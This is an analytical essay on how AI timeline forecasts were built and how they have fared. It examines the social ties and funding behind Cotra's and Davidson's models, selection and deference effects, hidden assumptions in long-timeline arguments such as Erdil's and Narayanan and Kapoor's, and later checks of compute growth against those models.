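A small number of people, many of whom know one another, built the models that forecasters of transformative AI rely on. Critics of short timelines suspect that these people already expected AI soon when they built the models, and that the models only put numbers on that belief. Yudkowsky accuses some of the same people of nearly the opposite. He thinks Open Philanthropy, which paid for Cotra's biological anchors model, was so cautious that it arrived at too late a date.

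### Funders, authors and friends

Alexander writes in *Biological Anchors* that Open Philanthropy asked Cotra for the report in 2020, and that the 169-page document was likely to affect millions of dollars in funding. The organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, also published Davidson's report on priors and has given grants to Epoch AI. Karnofsky, who oversaw its work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, drew on both reports for his own forecast.

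Much of the public record of what this circle believed beforehand comes from a dispute in December 2025, when Yudkowsky (2025) set out his accusation in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* and asked insiders to correct it. The LessWrong comments on that post quote a statement that Karnofsky published in 2016, four years before Cotra's report. In it, he named Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt as the technical advisers he had spoken with most. He called them close friends he had met through the charity evaluator GiveWell and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He warned that they were fairly junior and not a representative sample of researchers.

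In the same statement, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 above 10%, and wrote that this belief was important to how highly he planned to prioritise AI. Cotra's estimate of 15% for the same year was consistent with her employer's view, but so was any other figure above 10%. Karnofsky had not always been convinced. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) lists both the risks of advanced AI and the effective altruism community among the subjects on which his views had changed.

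Others in the circle expected AI sooner than Cotra's median of about 2050. Ord replied to Yudkowsky with figures from an exercise he ran in 2017 at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre. Eight people drew curves of their probabilities for AGI without seeing one another's. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. Ord's own was 2034, so he already had a fairly early median nine years before he wrote *Broad Timelines*, which puts it at 2038. The philosopher William MacAskill remembered two leading researchers arguing in 2017 for AGI within five years, and close advisers to Open Philanthropy expecting it in 10 to 20 years. His impression was that people around the funder generally expected AGI sooner than Cotra's report forecast.

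Kokotajlo's case supports the critics less well, because he didn't start out expecting AI soon. But his median forecast had already fallen to 2027 more than two years before METR published the time horizons that the model behind *AI 2027* extrapolated. That model can't have first persuaded him of the date, although it could still be right.

METR and Epoch AI have ties of their own. METR began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, and Cotra now works there. People at Epoch AI have not all expected AI soon. Ege Erdil, a former researcher there, expects the full automation of remote work only around 2045. The worry about Epoch AI is its funding. Sarma and colleagues recount that OpenAI paid for its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed to the benchmark didn't learn this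 until the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. An AI company gains from looking close to AGI, so anyone who uses its scores in a forecast should know who paid for the test.

Barnett wrote in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* that the report barely reduced uncertainty compared with what many effective altruists and rationalists (an overlapping community centred on LessWrong) had believed before 2020. He had thought AI was very roughly 10 to 100 years away, and he still did. He credited Cotra with rebutting forecasts of several centuries, but said few people he knew had taken those seriously. If Barnett is right, the report justified an existing range of opinion in more detail. That helps anyone who wants to check the reasoning, but it shouldn't have made people who already held that opinion much more confident in it.

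### Who chooses to forecast AI

People who expect transformative AI soon have more reason than others to spend their careers studying when it will arrive. Suppose half of all well-informed people give it a 10% chance within ten years, half give it 40%, and the second group is four times as likely to take up forecasting it. The average estimate would then be 25% among all of them but 34% among the forecasters, even if nobody had made an error in reasoning.

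Surveys show gaps in the direction this would predict. When Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled several groups in 2012 and 2013, people who had attended conferences on AGI gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2040. The most-cited AI researchers who replied gave 2050. In a 2019 survey described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences gave a combined answer of 2060. The middle answer in Ord's exercise was 26 years earlier than that.

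A gap like this doesn't show which group is right, because people who study a question may also learn something from studying it. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had thought more about the risks of AI seemed to rate those risks higher. Thinking about the risks may have worried them, or they may have thought about them more because they were already worried. One survey can't separate these explanations.

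Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. In a passage quoted by Sarma and colleagues, they found expert predictions "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". Forecasters tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they were writing, though the dataset is limited. This gives us less reason to think experts can predict AI's arrival better than other people, but it doesn't support the idea that they are biased towards early dates. If the field had strongly selected for people who expected AI soon, experts should have predicted earlier dates than non-experts.

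The 2022 forecasting tournament allowed a better comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 participants, including superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. The superforecasters expected slower AI progress than the specialists did. By mid-2025, 38 of the short-term questions had resolved, and the two groups had done about equally well overall, so the superforecasters' forecasts were no more reliable as a correction to the specialists'. But the questions covered several kinds of risk, so equal overall scores don't mean that the groups were equally good at forecasting AI.

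### Counting one opinion many times

Agreement among forecasters is worth less if they got their views from one another. Suppose n forecasters are equally reliable, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Their average is then as reliable as the average of this many independent forecasters:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5 between forecasters, ten are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to just under 2. With a correlation of 0.1, ten are equivalent to 5.3 and a hundred to 9.2.

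No one knows how strongly timeline forecasters' views are correlated, but the correlation is probably not small. Karnofsky relied on Cotra and Davidson, Christiano advised Cotra, and Kokotajlo regards his own work as building on hers. *AI 2027* had five authors but followed Kokotajlo's date, so it does not represent five separate forecasts of 2027. One of the other four later explained that they had found 2027 plausible and that Kokotajlo was leading the project, and added that it might have been reasonable to push for a compromise.

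A researcher who had worked at a centre funded by Open Philanthropy commented on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He thought some communities deferred to the funder a great deal, mostly because its staff had a reputation as good thinkers. He thought rationalists deferred to Yudkowsky for much the same reason, and that both groups underestimated how much they deferred. He also recalled that someone at Open Philanthropy had refused to tell him their view on a question because they didn't want grantees to adopt the funder's beliefs. He found this frustrating at the time.

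*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that, on balance, Yudkowsky's estimates deserve no more weight than those of other established researchers. It accepts that he may have thought about AI risk for longer than anyone else, but points to a series of dramatic and seemingly overconfident predictions he has made about technology.

Double counting doesn't always change the answer. If the three people who gave 2034 in Ord's exercise had all taken it from one colleague, counting them once would still put the middle answer between 2034 and 2035. But that answer would be based on six opinions instead of eight, so there would be less reason to be confident in it.

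### Stopping at an acceptable answer

A modeller who enters only honest numbers can still bias a result by checking unwelcome answers harder than welcome ones. Suppose each careful attempt at a model is equally likely to give a 10%, 20% or 30% chance of transformative AI in the next decade. A modeller who starts again whenever the answer is 10% will publish 25% on average, while one who starts again whenever it is 30% will publish 15% on average.

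Direct evidence is scarce because people rarely publish the versions they abandoned. Kokotajlo's account of how he used Cotra's spreadsheet is about as close as outsiders can get. He went through the inputs, changed each to what he thought was more accurate, and got a median of around 2030 instead of 2050. Yudkowsky asked why, if the same method could produce either date, people didn't admit that they started with an intuition and then looked for inputs to match it.

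Kokotajlo didn't think that had happened to him. He remembered that playing with the model had shifted his intuitions, and the fall in his median after 2018 is at least consistent with this. But he agreed that people tend to fit models to their intuitions, and said that intuition is still central to his own work. He values models for helping him spell out what he thinks and sometimes change it. That seems sensible, but it also means that his model's date partly reflects his judgement, so the two shouldn't count as separate pieces of evidence.

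### Was the funder too cautious?

Yudkowsky thinks Open Philanthropy leaned towards expecting AI later. Around 2020, he says, it held that AGI was about 30 years off and had at most a 10% chance of ending in utter ruin. He believes it reached these views invalidly, let them control its funding, and promoted them at the expense of better ones. He argues that an institution can ask a sincere analyst for a long report and still end up with a conclusion that doesn't shock anybody there. He accepts that the staff were earnest, but thinks they didn't realise how hard it is to form beliefs that "aren't influenced by what plays well with our funders and friends".

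He thinks concessions such as "at least 10% by 2036" are part of the harm. He compares those who make them to an expensively dressed expert on a sinking steamship who announces a 10% chance that it will go down within the week while someone else is trying to get the passengers into lifeboats.

There is some evidence that the frameworks were built by people who already expected AI soon. Cotra's median of about 2050 was close to the 2060 that ordinary machine-learning researchers gave in 2019, but later than what MacAskill remembers people around Open Philanthropy believing. One commenter recalled a confidential talk in 2018 by about two people who worked closely with the funder. They took short timelines seriously but didn't want to say so publicly, because they feared others would hear that AI was important and miss that it was dangerous. This is one person's memory, and the speakers' reluctance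 to go public doesn't imply that anyone altered a model. Still, it suggests that the timelines people gave in public were longer than the ones they held in private.

The strongest objections in the replies were to the claim about funding. Karnofsky wrote that between 2016 and 2022 he had spent significant time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if only ten, five or three years remained. He had thought a 10% to 50% chance of transformative AI by 2036 was plenty to justify urgent action. Another commenter argued that much of Open Philanthropy's work would have made no sense if it had assumed AI was more than 30 years away. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, an Open Philanthropy employee answering a related complaint from Yudkowsky wrote that the organisation has no single institutional view.

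The publication record also counts against deliberate caution. After his work on priors, Davidson published a model of how AI could speed up its own development, which pointed to considerably earlier dates than Cotra's. The report came out two months after ChatGPT, when short timelines had become easier to discuss, but Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have held it back for that reason. Someone who helped build the model confirmed that the basic version existed by December 2021 and that the report was essentially finished before ChatGPT appeared.

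The replies are weaker on the date. A funder can prepare for early arrival while publishing a distant median, and Karnofsky conceded that his old forecast might count as a bad one, depending on how foreseeable the last few years were. He now gives more than a 50% chance by about 2031. Others said it is too early to call the 2020 forecast wrong. titotal pointed out that AGI hasn't arrived. Barnett pointed out that Cotra was forecasting a tenfold acceleration in economic growth, and he still thinks a median of around 2050 is reasonable for that.

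Yudkowsky extended his theory to the superforecasters, suggesting that a funder can hire such a group and get the answers it wants. A commenter replied that the superforecasters had disagreed with Open Philanthropy too much for that. Cotra had projected a billion-dollar training run in 2025, whereas in 2022 the superforecasters expected the largest run to cost $35 million in 2024 and $100 million in 2030. Open Philanthropy also states that it provided no funding specifically for the tournament. Yudkowsky answered that the funder may have signalled that it wanted to hear disagreement in the cautious direction. The commenter replied that one could just as easily imagine it wanting forecasts more extreme than its own, so as to look moderate.

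If a theory of institutional pressure can explain both agreement and disagreement, neither is much evidence for it. Yudkowsky conceded some ground here, allowing that the superforecasters may have honestly been bad at forecasting AI. He also has a stake, because the institute he founded had sought money from Open Philanthropy and he believed that these views determined its chances of getting it. His charge may still be right about Cotra's median, but correcting for it would make her forecast earlier, which would not support critics who think it was already too early.

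### What an argument's origin can change

Rejecting a claim because of its origin is the genetic fallacy. If Cotra's inputs are right and she made no arithmetic errors, her result is correct regardless of who funded it or whom she married. Likewise, the fact that Yudkowsky's institute wanted a grant does not weaken his objection that brains and machines use compute too differently to be compared.

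A framework's origins do matter where readers have to trust its author's judgement. Cotra's weights on the anchors and Davidson's weights on his trials rest on judgements that neither could fully explain. Such a judgement is weaker evidence the more likely the person was to reach it even if it were wrong.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that transformative AI will arrive early, and then hears a forecaster endorse that view. If the forecaster would endorse it 80% of the time when it is true and 60% of the time when it is false, the reader should move only to 25%. If those rates were 60% and 20%, the reader should move to 43%. The forecaster's endorsement rates stop mattering once the forecaster gives reasons the reader can check.

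If critics show that a circle of friends favoured early dates, readers have reason to give the group's unexplained judgements less weight and to count its members as fewer independent opinions, but this doesn't show that the dates are wrong. A reader who discounts the group entirely is left with their earlier beliefs, whose origins can be questioned too.

### Attempts to correct for bias

In March 2023, Open Philanthropy launched a contest with cash prizes for new considerations that could change its views on AI timelines and risk. Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* reports that the contest received 135 entries and that six winners shared $225,000. Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for its write-up of the 2022 tournament, in which the superforecasters had been much less impressed by AI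 than Open Philanthropy was.

Yudkowsky complained that all the contest money predictably went to people arguing for longer timelines and lower risk, while the funder's own staff later moved toward shorter timelines and higher risk. Whether this shows bias depends on what people submitted. If nine in ten entries argued for longer timelines and lower risk, six winners picked at random would all have done so 53% of the time, but if the entries were evenly split, that would have happened less than 2% of the time. People who think a funder is too worried about AI may have been more likely to enter a contest to change its mind.

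Outside reviews have mostly improved people's understanding of the methods, and Davidson's reviews did not change his 8% estimate. Publishing the models has done more to change the estimates. Cotra's spreadsheet let Kokotajlo and Alexander enter their own values and get medians of about 2030 and 2065. The published code for *AI 2027* allowed titotal to write a critique that led the forecasters to drop one of their arguments.

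Sarma and colleagues think such scrutiny is far too rare. Single teams or individuals produce most of the influential models, and the review found no systematic effort by independent researchers to reproduce the results or look for coding errors. Sarma and colleagues want institutions independent of the AI companies to do this routinely, as happens in climate modelling. One such check was done only because titotal, a pseudonymous physicist, happened to take an interest. Cotra and Kokotajlo both gave feedback on the review, but so did Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic of fast change.

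## Do long-timeline forecasts contain hidden assumptions too?

People who expect transformative AI to arrive late also have to decide what to count, which trend to follow and what would qualify as arrival. Their choices attract less criticism, perhaps because "nothing dramatic will happen soon" hardly sounds like a forecast. Their choices can be tested in the same way, by swapping each for an equally defensible one.

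### Counting years and assuming no change

A prior over calendar years easily produces a late forecast. It gave Davidson a 4% chance by 2036, compared with 15% when he used growth in compute. It gives 1966 the same weight as 2026, although at Davidson's growth rate of 11% a year, researchers would be doing about 500 times as much AI research in 2026 as in 1966. A forecaster might still prefer calendar years, for instance because they think good ideas don't come faster when more people join a field, but that claim about how research works needs evidence.

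*The basic argument for AI safety* contains a small version of the broad-uncertainty argument. Nobody can be confident that superintelligence is more than a decade away, so a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance that it comes within five years. A critic answered that there are many possible decades, each with only a very small chance of being the one. But that chance depends on how many decades the critic counts. If the probability is spread evenly over a thousand years, the next five get 0.5%, but over a hundred years they get 5%. To get below 1%, the critic has to spread it over more than 500 years, and not knowing when superintelligence will come is no reason to choose a range that long.

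Other people treat "no change" as a default that needs no arithmetic, though it could mean either that AI's abilities stay the same or that they keep improving at the same rate. Williams reports that the time horizon of the best models has doubled roughly every three to four months since 2024. If that rate continues, horizons will grow between eightfold and sixteenfold in the next year, while for horizons to stay the same, the trend has to stop now. A sceptic can reasonably doubt that software tasks are a good guide to everything else, but neither reading is a neutral starting point.

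### Erdil's twenty years

Ege Erdil's forecast is worth testing because he explains how he arrived at the date. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gives a median of about 20 years for the full automation of remote work, or roughly 2045, and a 30% chance within ten years. That 30% is about twice the probability that Cotra's model gave to transformative AI by 2036, though the milestones differ. Erdil notes that most people would call his forecast aggressive, and only people who work on AI consider it late.

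Erdil asks anyone who thinks that little progress remains which trend they are extending. No benchmark measures how much remote work AI could automate, and extending the trend in workers' share of the American economy would put the date a century or more away. He chose to extend Nvidia's revenue because the company publishes figures every quarter and sells chips to the whole industry. His target was an estimate of what the world pays people for work they could do from home. Americans earn about $7.4 trillion a year from such jobs. He multiplied that by four to cover the whole world, then lowered the result from about $30 trillion to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer jobs of this kind.

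If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. If it kept growing by the same number of dollars each quarter, as it had since early 2023, it would take centuries. Erdil thinks the first projection is unrealistic and the second far too pessimistic. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000. He assumes that Nvidia's growth rate falls by about 30% each time its revenue doubles. The exact figure affects the date, he writes, but "anything pricing in some slowdown" leads to a multi-decade timeline.

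Rough arithmetic contradicts this. Suppose revenue has to double seven times and the first doubling takes a year.

| Fall in the growth rate with each doubling | Time for seven doublings |
|---|---|
| None | 7 years |
| 10% | 10 years |
| 20% | 15 years |
| 30% | 26 years |
| 50% | 127 years |

Even with a mild slowdown, full automation is about ten years away. Erdil argues openly that a slowdown is coming, and Nvidia's growth rate was already falling when he wrote. But a date in the 2040s requires a severe slowdown, and the end of the dotcom boom is weak evidence of how severe this one will be.

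The $20 trillion target contains a less visible choice. It assumes that buyers will spend about as much on AI chips as they now pay the people whom AI replaces. If AI did the work for a tenth of the price, and buyers wanted no more of it than before, the target would be $2 trillion. Revenue would then need fewer than four doublings, which would take about six years even with the 30% slowdown. (Buyers would probably want more work done at that price, so the real target would fall by less.)

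Erdil has an answer to this elsewhere in the essay, but he doesn't connect it to the target. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the kind of research that AI agents do. He expects the advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on work that human brains do well, so the last jobs to be automated will at first cost about as much to automate as to staff. He also calculated that the AI industry earned only about $10,000 a year per high-end chip, close to the world's average output per person, and that this figure had not risen since ChatGPT appeared. This is a serious defence, but someone who read only the revenue argument wouldn't know that the date depends on it.

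Erdil's other estimate of 20 years starts from the brain, as Cotra's model did. He assumes that AI will at first need at least as much computation as the people it replaces, and that all the world's brains together perform about 10^25 FLOP per second. On present trends in chip prices, $10 trillion a year would buy ten times that much in 20 years. Assuming instead that the world's compute will keep tripling every year would give an earlier date, but that assumption is less defensible. Nvidia's data-centre chips performed about 4 × 10^21 FLOP per second in total at the end of 2024, and tripling from there would match the world's brains by early 2032. But a dollar buys only about 26% more computation each year, so companies would by then have to spend nearly $50 trillion a year, almost half of what the world produces. The doubtful part of Erdil's calculation is its use of brains to measure what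 machines need, which Yudkowsky also attacked in Cotra's model.

Erdil must also assume, as he openly does, that AI won't greatly speed up its own development through better software alone. He expects shortages of experimental compute and real-world data to prevent this, and he doesn't think an AI researcher's job is much easier to automate than remote work in general. He concedes that these arguments are "not very strong" and that such a speed-up is about as likely as not if they fail. Yet he gives only a 10% chance of a tenfold acceleration in the next decade, which implies that he is about 80% confident in the arguments. That seems high, given his own view of their strength. Someone who gave the arguments even odds would put the chance of the acceleration at 25%. If the acceleration always led to full automation within the decade, Erdil's ten-year forecast would then rise from 30% to 42%.

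Long-timeline forecasts can assume that current limits on AI will last, but they may not. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* describes a 2013 forecast by Frey and Osborne, who expected automation to depend on programmers planning explicitly for every contingency. Later developments in AI overturned that expectation.

A stricter milestone moves Erdil's date again. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, his median for American economic growth above 5% a year is between 2055 and 2060, 10 to 15 years after his median for remote work. Requiring "full" automation also makes the date later, because the last few tasks are the hardest to automate. Erdil names his milestone each time, but the assumption becomes hidden when somebody quotes the later date as his forecast for "AGI".

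### Adoption at human speed

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. They expect adoption to take longest, as it did with electricity, and put AI's transformative effects on "the timescale of decades". They call this the median outcome but attach no probabilities to it, and they say the essay sets out a worldview and doesn't answer objections point by point.

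The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, quotes much of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence in its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The two had listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a convict will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. One tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals. Although 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

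That last figure measures how far adoption had got, not how fast it was growing. To reach half of all working hours, use would have to double roughly four to seven times. That would take four to seven years if use doubles every year, and 12 to 20 if it doubles every three years. The same survey fits both a fast forecast and a slow one. Choosing between them depends on the comparison with electricity, and someone who compared AI with other software would choose differently.

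AI Futures Project argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace. Hospitals may be slow to buy prediction tools, but one study found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, many without waiting for their institutions. The group's scenario mainly requires quick adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces, and AI companies already use their newest models. This reply is strong where fast adopters can pull ahead of slow ones, but weaker where everyone has to wait for the same regulator.

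The two sides also disagree about whether real-world testing limits how fast AI can learn. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because developers couldn't safely put many unfinished cars on the road. AI Futures Project answers that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice. It blames the delay on AI's inefficient use of data and sees no reason why that inefficiency should last. The example suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor treat a present weakness as a lasting limit. But better use of data can't remove every delay. A drug trial that has to show patients are still alive after five years takes five years, however quickly the AI learns.

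Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) have since narrowed their claim. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they reduced it to the point that AI does good and harm when people deploy it, so people have many chances to shape the results. They called this "a very weak claim" and allowed that parts of the framework might eventually need revision. They also said the claim would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the system.

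Ten months later, Narayanan (2026) attached a condition to the claim. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, he told a machine-learning conference that the framework was correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one caused by AI improving itself. He added that nothing a company might achieve in its laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation that will study such bottlenecks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and still think human and organisational change will set the pace, but they now start their analysis from the bottlenecks. If clinical trials delay AI's medical benefits, for example, they want to know how to make the trials faster.

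The essay is explicitly about the adoption premise, but the new condition matters more for forecasting. Someone who sees a 40% chance of such a discontinuity within ten years can accept the whole framework and still learn from it only about the other 60%. Kapoor and colleagues are at least looking for evidence on this. They asked AI agents to do open-ended research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

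Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, thinks that the AI revolution could take a century and that society resists change more than it did in earlier eras. Even if he's right, we can infer little from a revolution's end date about when it will first be large enough to count as transformative.

### Superforecasters and the price of a training run

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 contest that included superforecasters, asked about several inputs to Cotra's model, but not about how much compute transformative AI would require. The widest disagreement was about the cost of training runs. The superforecasters expected the largest training run of 2030 to cost $100 million, a tenth of the $1 billion Cotra had projected for 2025, and even the participant at the 95th percentile expected only $250 million.

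If spending continued to grow at the superforecasters' pace, nearly tripling every six years, the largest training run in 2036 would cost about $290 million, compared with $45 billion on Cotra's trends. At Christiano's 5% per order of magnitude, that gap of about 2.2 orders of magnitude lowers the chance of transformative AI by 2036 by about 11 percentage points, which is most of the 15% that Cotra's model gave. Entering the tournament's forecasts for hardware, spending and algorithms into the model moves its median from about 2050 to about 2090, even if the estimate of how hard transformative AI is to build stays the same.

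The forecasters gave reasons for expecting chips to improve slowly, including physical limits, scarce materials and the growing difficulty of further progress. They also wrote in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT was released or outsiders knew much about GPT-4, which had probably already cost more than they expected for 2024. Their spending forecast is harder to excuse. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, roughly half of it as compute, and GPT-3 had since persuaded many people that larger runs were worth paying for. Kokotajlo said he was baffled that the forecasters were so far off.

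An analyst who worked with the tournament's organisers expected Cotra to be closer to the truth on four of five inputs, all except how quickly better algorithms would reduce the compute requirement. The analyst's own inputs gave about a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2050, slightly more than Cotra's original model. The analyst did not adopt this as a personal forecast because it still used Cotra's estimate of the compute requirement.

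The 2090 date contains a hidden assumption that spending on training is unrelated to how much compute transformative AI requires. This assumption comes from combining the superforecasters' view of spending with Cotra's view of the compute requirement, not from the superforecasters themselves. Companies spend more on training when they can see that it works, so a forecaster who thought the requirement was low would probably have expected larger budgets as well. The combined forecast may describe a set of beliefs that nobody in the tournament held.

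### Which side has more to prove?

Sceptics say forecasts of early transformative AI need stronger evidence than forecasts of later arrival because they are extraordinary claims. Williams breaks the view he doubts into three claims: AI will automate most AI research within a few years, superintelligence will quickly follow, and the world will change radically soon after. If each is 60% likely given the ones before it, the chance of all three is about 22%.

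The late forecasts are extraordinary too. Erdil expects AI to be able to do all the world's remote work by about 2045, and Narayanan compares AI to the industrial revolution. As Williams observes, the strongest sceptical arguments concern the speed and scale of the change rather than its direction. The lack of precedent counts against a forecast of 2045 almost as much as one of 2035. To prefer the later date, a sceptic needs evidence about speed, such as Erdil's on revenue or Narayanan and Kapoor's on adoption.

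Defenders of early dates can answer that a late forecast is right only if every fast route fails. Suppose there are five routes, among them larger training runs, AI that speeds up research and a new learning method, and each has a 10% chance of succeeding within ten years. The chance that at least one succeeds is 41% if the routes are independent and 10% if they all succeed or fail together. The true figure probably lies between the two, because most of the routes need the same chips and investors. So this argument also depends on an assumption about how closely the routes are connected, and people who list the routes seldom state it.

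theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, shifts the burden in another way. AI has acquired so many abilities that anyone who names a task it can't learn should now have to explain why. Developers could simply pay people to record themselves doing the task and train the next model on the recordings. This works well against a sceptic who says "never". It doesn't give a date, because somebody still has to make useful recordings for thousands of occupations, and that could take three years or thirty.

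### Weighing two doubtful forecasts

Critics can find replaceable choices in both short- and long-timeline forecasts, but this doesn't justify giving the forecasts equal weight. Doing so applies the principle of indifference again, and the result depends on how many models somebody has listed. If a doubtful early model gives transformative AI a 40% chance of arriving in the next decade and a doubtful late one gives it 5%, the average is 22.5%. Adding a second late model that has different faults but also gives 5% lowers the average to 17%.

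Showing that an author gave no argument for a choice weakens the case for that forecast without supporting a rival one. The weight given to each forecast has to come from evidence about the choices themselves, which favours different sides on different points. AI has improved as developers used more compute, which is a reason to count compute instead of years. The cost of chips supports Erdil's doubt that compute can keep tripling until it matches the world's brains. Even in 2022, Microsoft's investment was a reason to expect training runs costing more than $100 million.

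Suppose the combined evidence is three times as likely under the early model as under the late one. A reader who initially trusted both models equally should then give the early model 75% of the weight, which implies a 31% chance of transformative AI in the next decade. If the evidence favoured the late model by the same factor, the chance would be 14%. Each model is as open to criticism in the first case as in the second.

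## How have forecasts built on these assumptions fared so far?

Transformative AI hasn't arrived, so nobody can yet score the forecasts of its date. Cotra's model gave it about a 15% chance by 2036, and Davidson gave AGI an 8% chance by then, so neither forecast would be proved wrong if that year passed without it. But the forecasts also depended on predictions that can already be checked, such as how fast compute would grow and how well AI would do on particular tests, and the results show which way some of the assumptions erred.

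### Compute grew much faster than the models assumed

In 2025 John Crox checked Davidson's 2023 model, which extends Cotra's by letting AI speed up its own development. The model put full economic automation in about 2040, meaning that AI could do every task people were paid for in 2020, at a competitive price and after at most a year of preparation. Crox's *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* reports that the model had effective compute growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Epoch AI measured training compute growing by a factor of four to five a year and algorithms becoming about three times as efficient each year, which Crox combined into effective compute growing by a factor of about 12 a year.

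Alexander discusses this check in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and gives a figure of 10.7 times a year. He also writes that Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6 times, but this looks like a mistake, because 3.6 is his own figure for the actual growth in compute before counting better algorithms. Christiano summarizes Cotra's trends as a tenfold rise roughly every two and a half years, which also works out to 2.5 times a year. Over six years, the gap between 2.5 and 10.7 compounds to a factor of about 6,000.

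Algorithms account for a little over half of that gap, measured in orders of magnitude. In both models, algorithms improved by about 30% a year, but the measured rate was about 200%. Cotra had relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained image-recognition systems from different years and found that the compute needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers can't aim directly at a target that nobody has reached. Using the paper's rate unchanged would have closed less than a third of the gap between the 30% and 200% rates. According to Alexander, later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already made most of the gains, and hard ones.

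Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this input than on any other. Barnett was right to object that she had used single guesses for the growth rates, but he expected better numbers to push the forecast date later. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who had two more years of data, made the same objection and correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed.

The threefold yearly figure for algorithmic progress is also uncertain. Patel and Han's small-scale experiments imply a factor of about 1.9 a year. At that rate, effective compute would have grown by a factor of nearly seven a year, still far above what the models assumed.

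### What moved the date to 2030

Alexander says that Davidson's model gives 2030 once Crox enters Epoch AI's numbers, and that correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close. Crox's results for Davidson's model support this account less, because he changed two things.

| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
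| Faster growth in effective compute | Late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Faster growth accounts for about three to six of the roughly eleven years, depending on which change is applied first. The rest comes from cutting the compute requirement from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, which Crox calls the more debatable decision.

He estimated the new requirement from what AI could already do. He judged that the best systems of late 2024, at about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute, could automate 2.5% of AI research work. He kept Davidson's assumption that going from 1% to 100% takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute. His evidence for the 2.5% included METR tests in which AI systems matched human researchers who had about four hours for a machine-learning task. He admitted that the percentage was hard to ground in data and that anything from 1% to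 10% was plausible.

The assumption of six orders of magnitude matters more. Crox says the true number could be as low as one or as high as twelve. If it is twelve, and progress is spread evenly along the way, the requirement is above 10^36 FLOP, at least as high as the figure he replaced. Data on chips and algorithms since 2020 can't show which number is right. Someone who cites 2030 as the result of putting real data into the model is therefore relying on an assumption they haven't mentioned, although Crox stated it openly.

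His 2030 date is also an average of three scenarios. The first reaches full automation in 2026, the second in 2027 or 2028, and the third in 2035. In the first, AI comes close to solving all of FrontierMath's first three levels by about the end of 2025 and can do every task by the end of 2026. That scenario has already failed, because the best score on those levels was about 40% at about the end of 2025. The other two scenarios average about 2031.

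*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that the compute requirement was always the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Rough estimates work when each guess is off by a factor of about two, since the product of five such guesses will typically be off by less than a factor of five. They don't work if one of the quantities is irrelevant, as the critic thinks the nervous systems of ancient worms are. Alexander's defence is that the extreme anchors cancel out, so keeping only the human-brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the date. The critic compares this to an economic growth forecast that allows for both the return of Christ and the arrival of aliens. Those would cancel out too, but nobody would trust the rest of the forecast.

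That is a good reason to distrust how Cotra estimated the requirement, but it doesn't show that her number was wrong. We know only that roughly 10^29 FLOP, in 2020 terms, hasn't been enough so far. Cotra's weights implied only about a 5% chance that this much would be enough, so the result hardly tests her model. It fits a requirement of 10^31 FLOP as well as it fits one of 10^37.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

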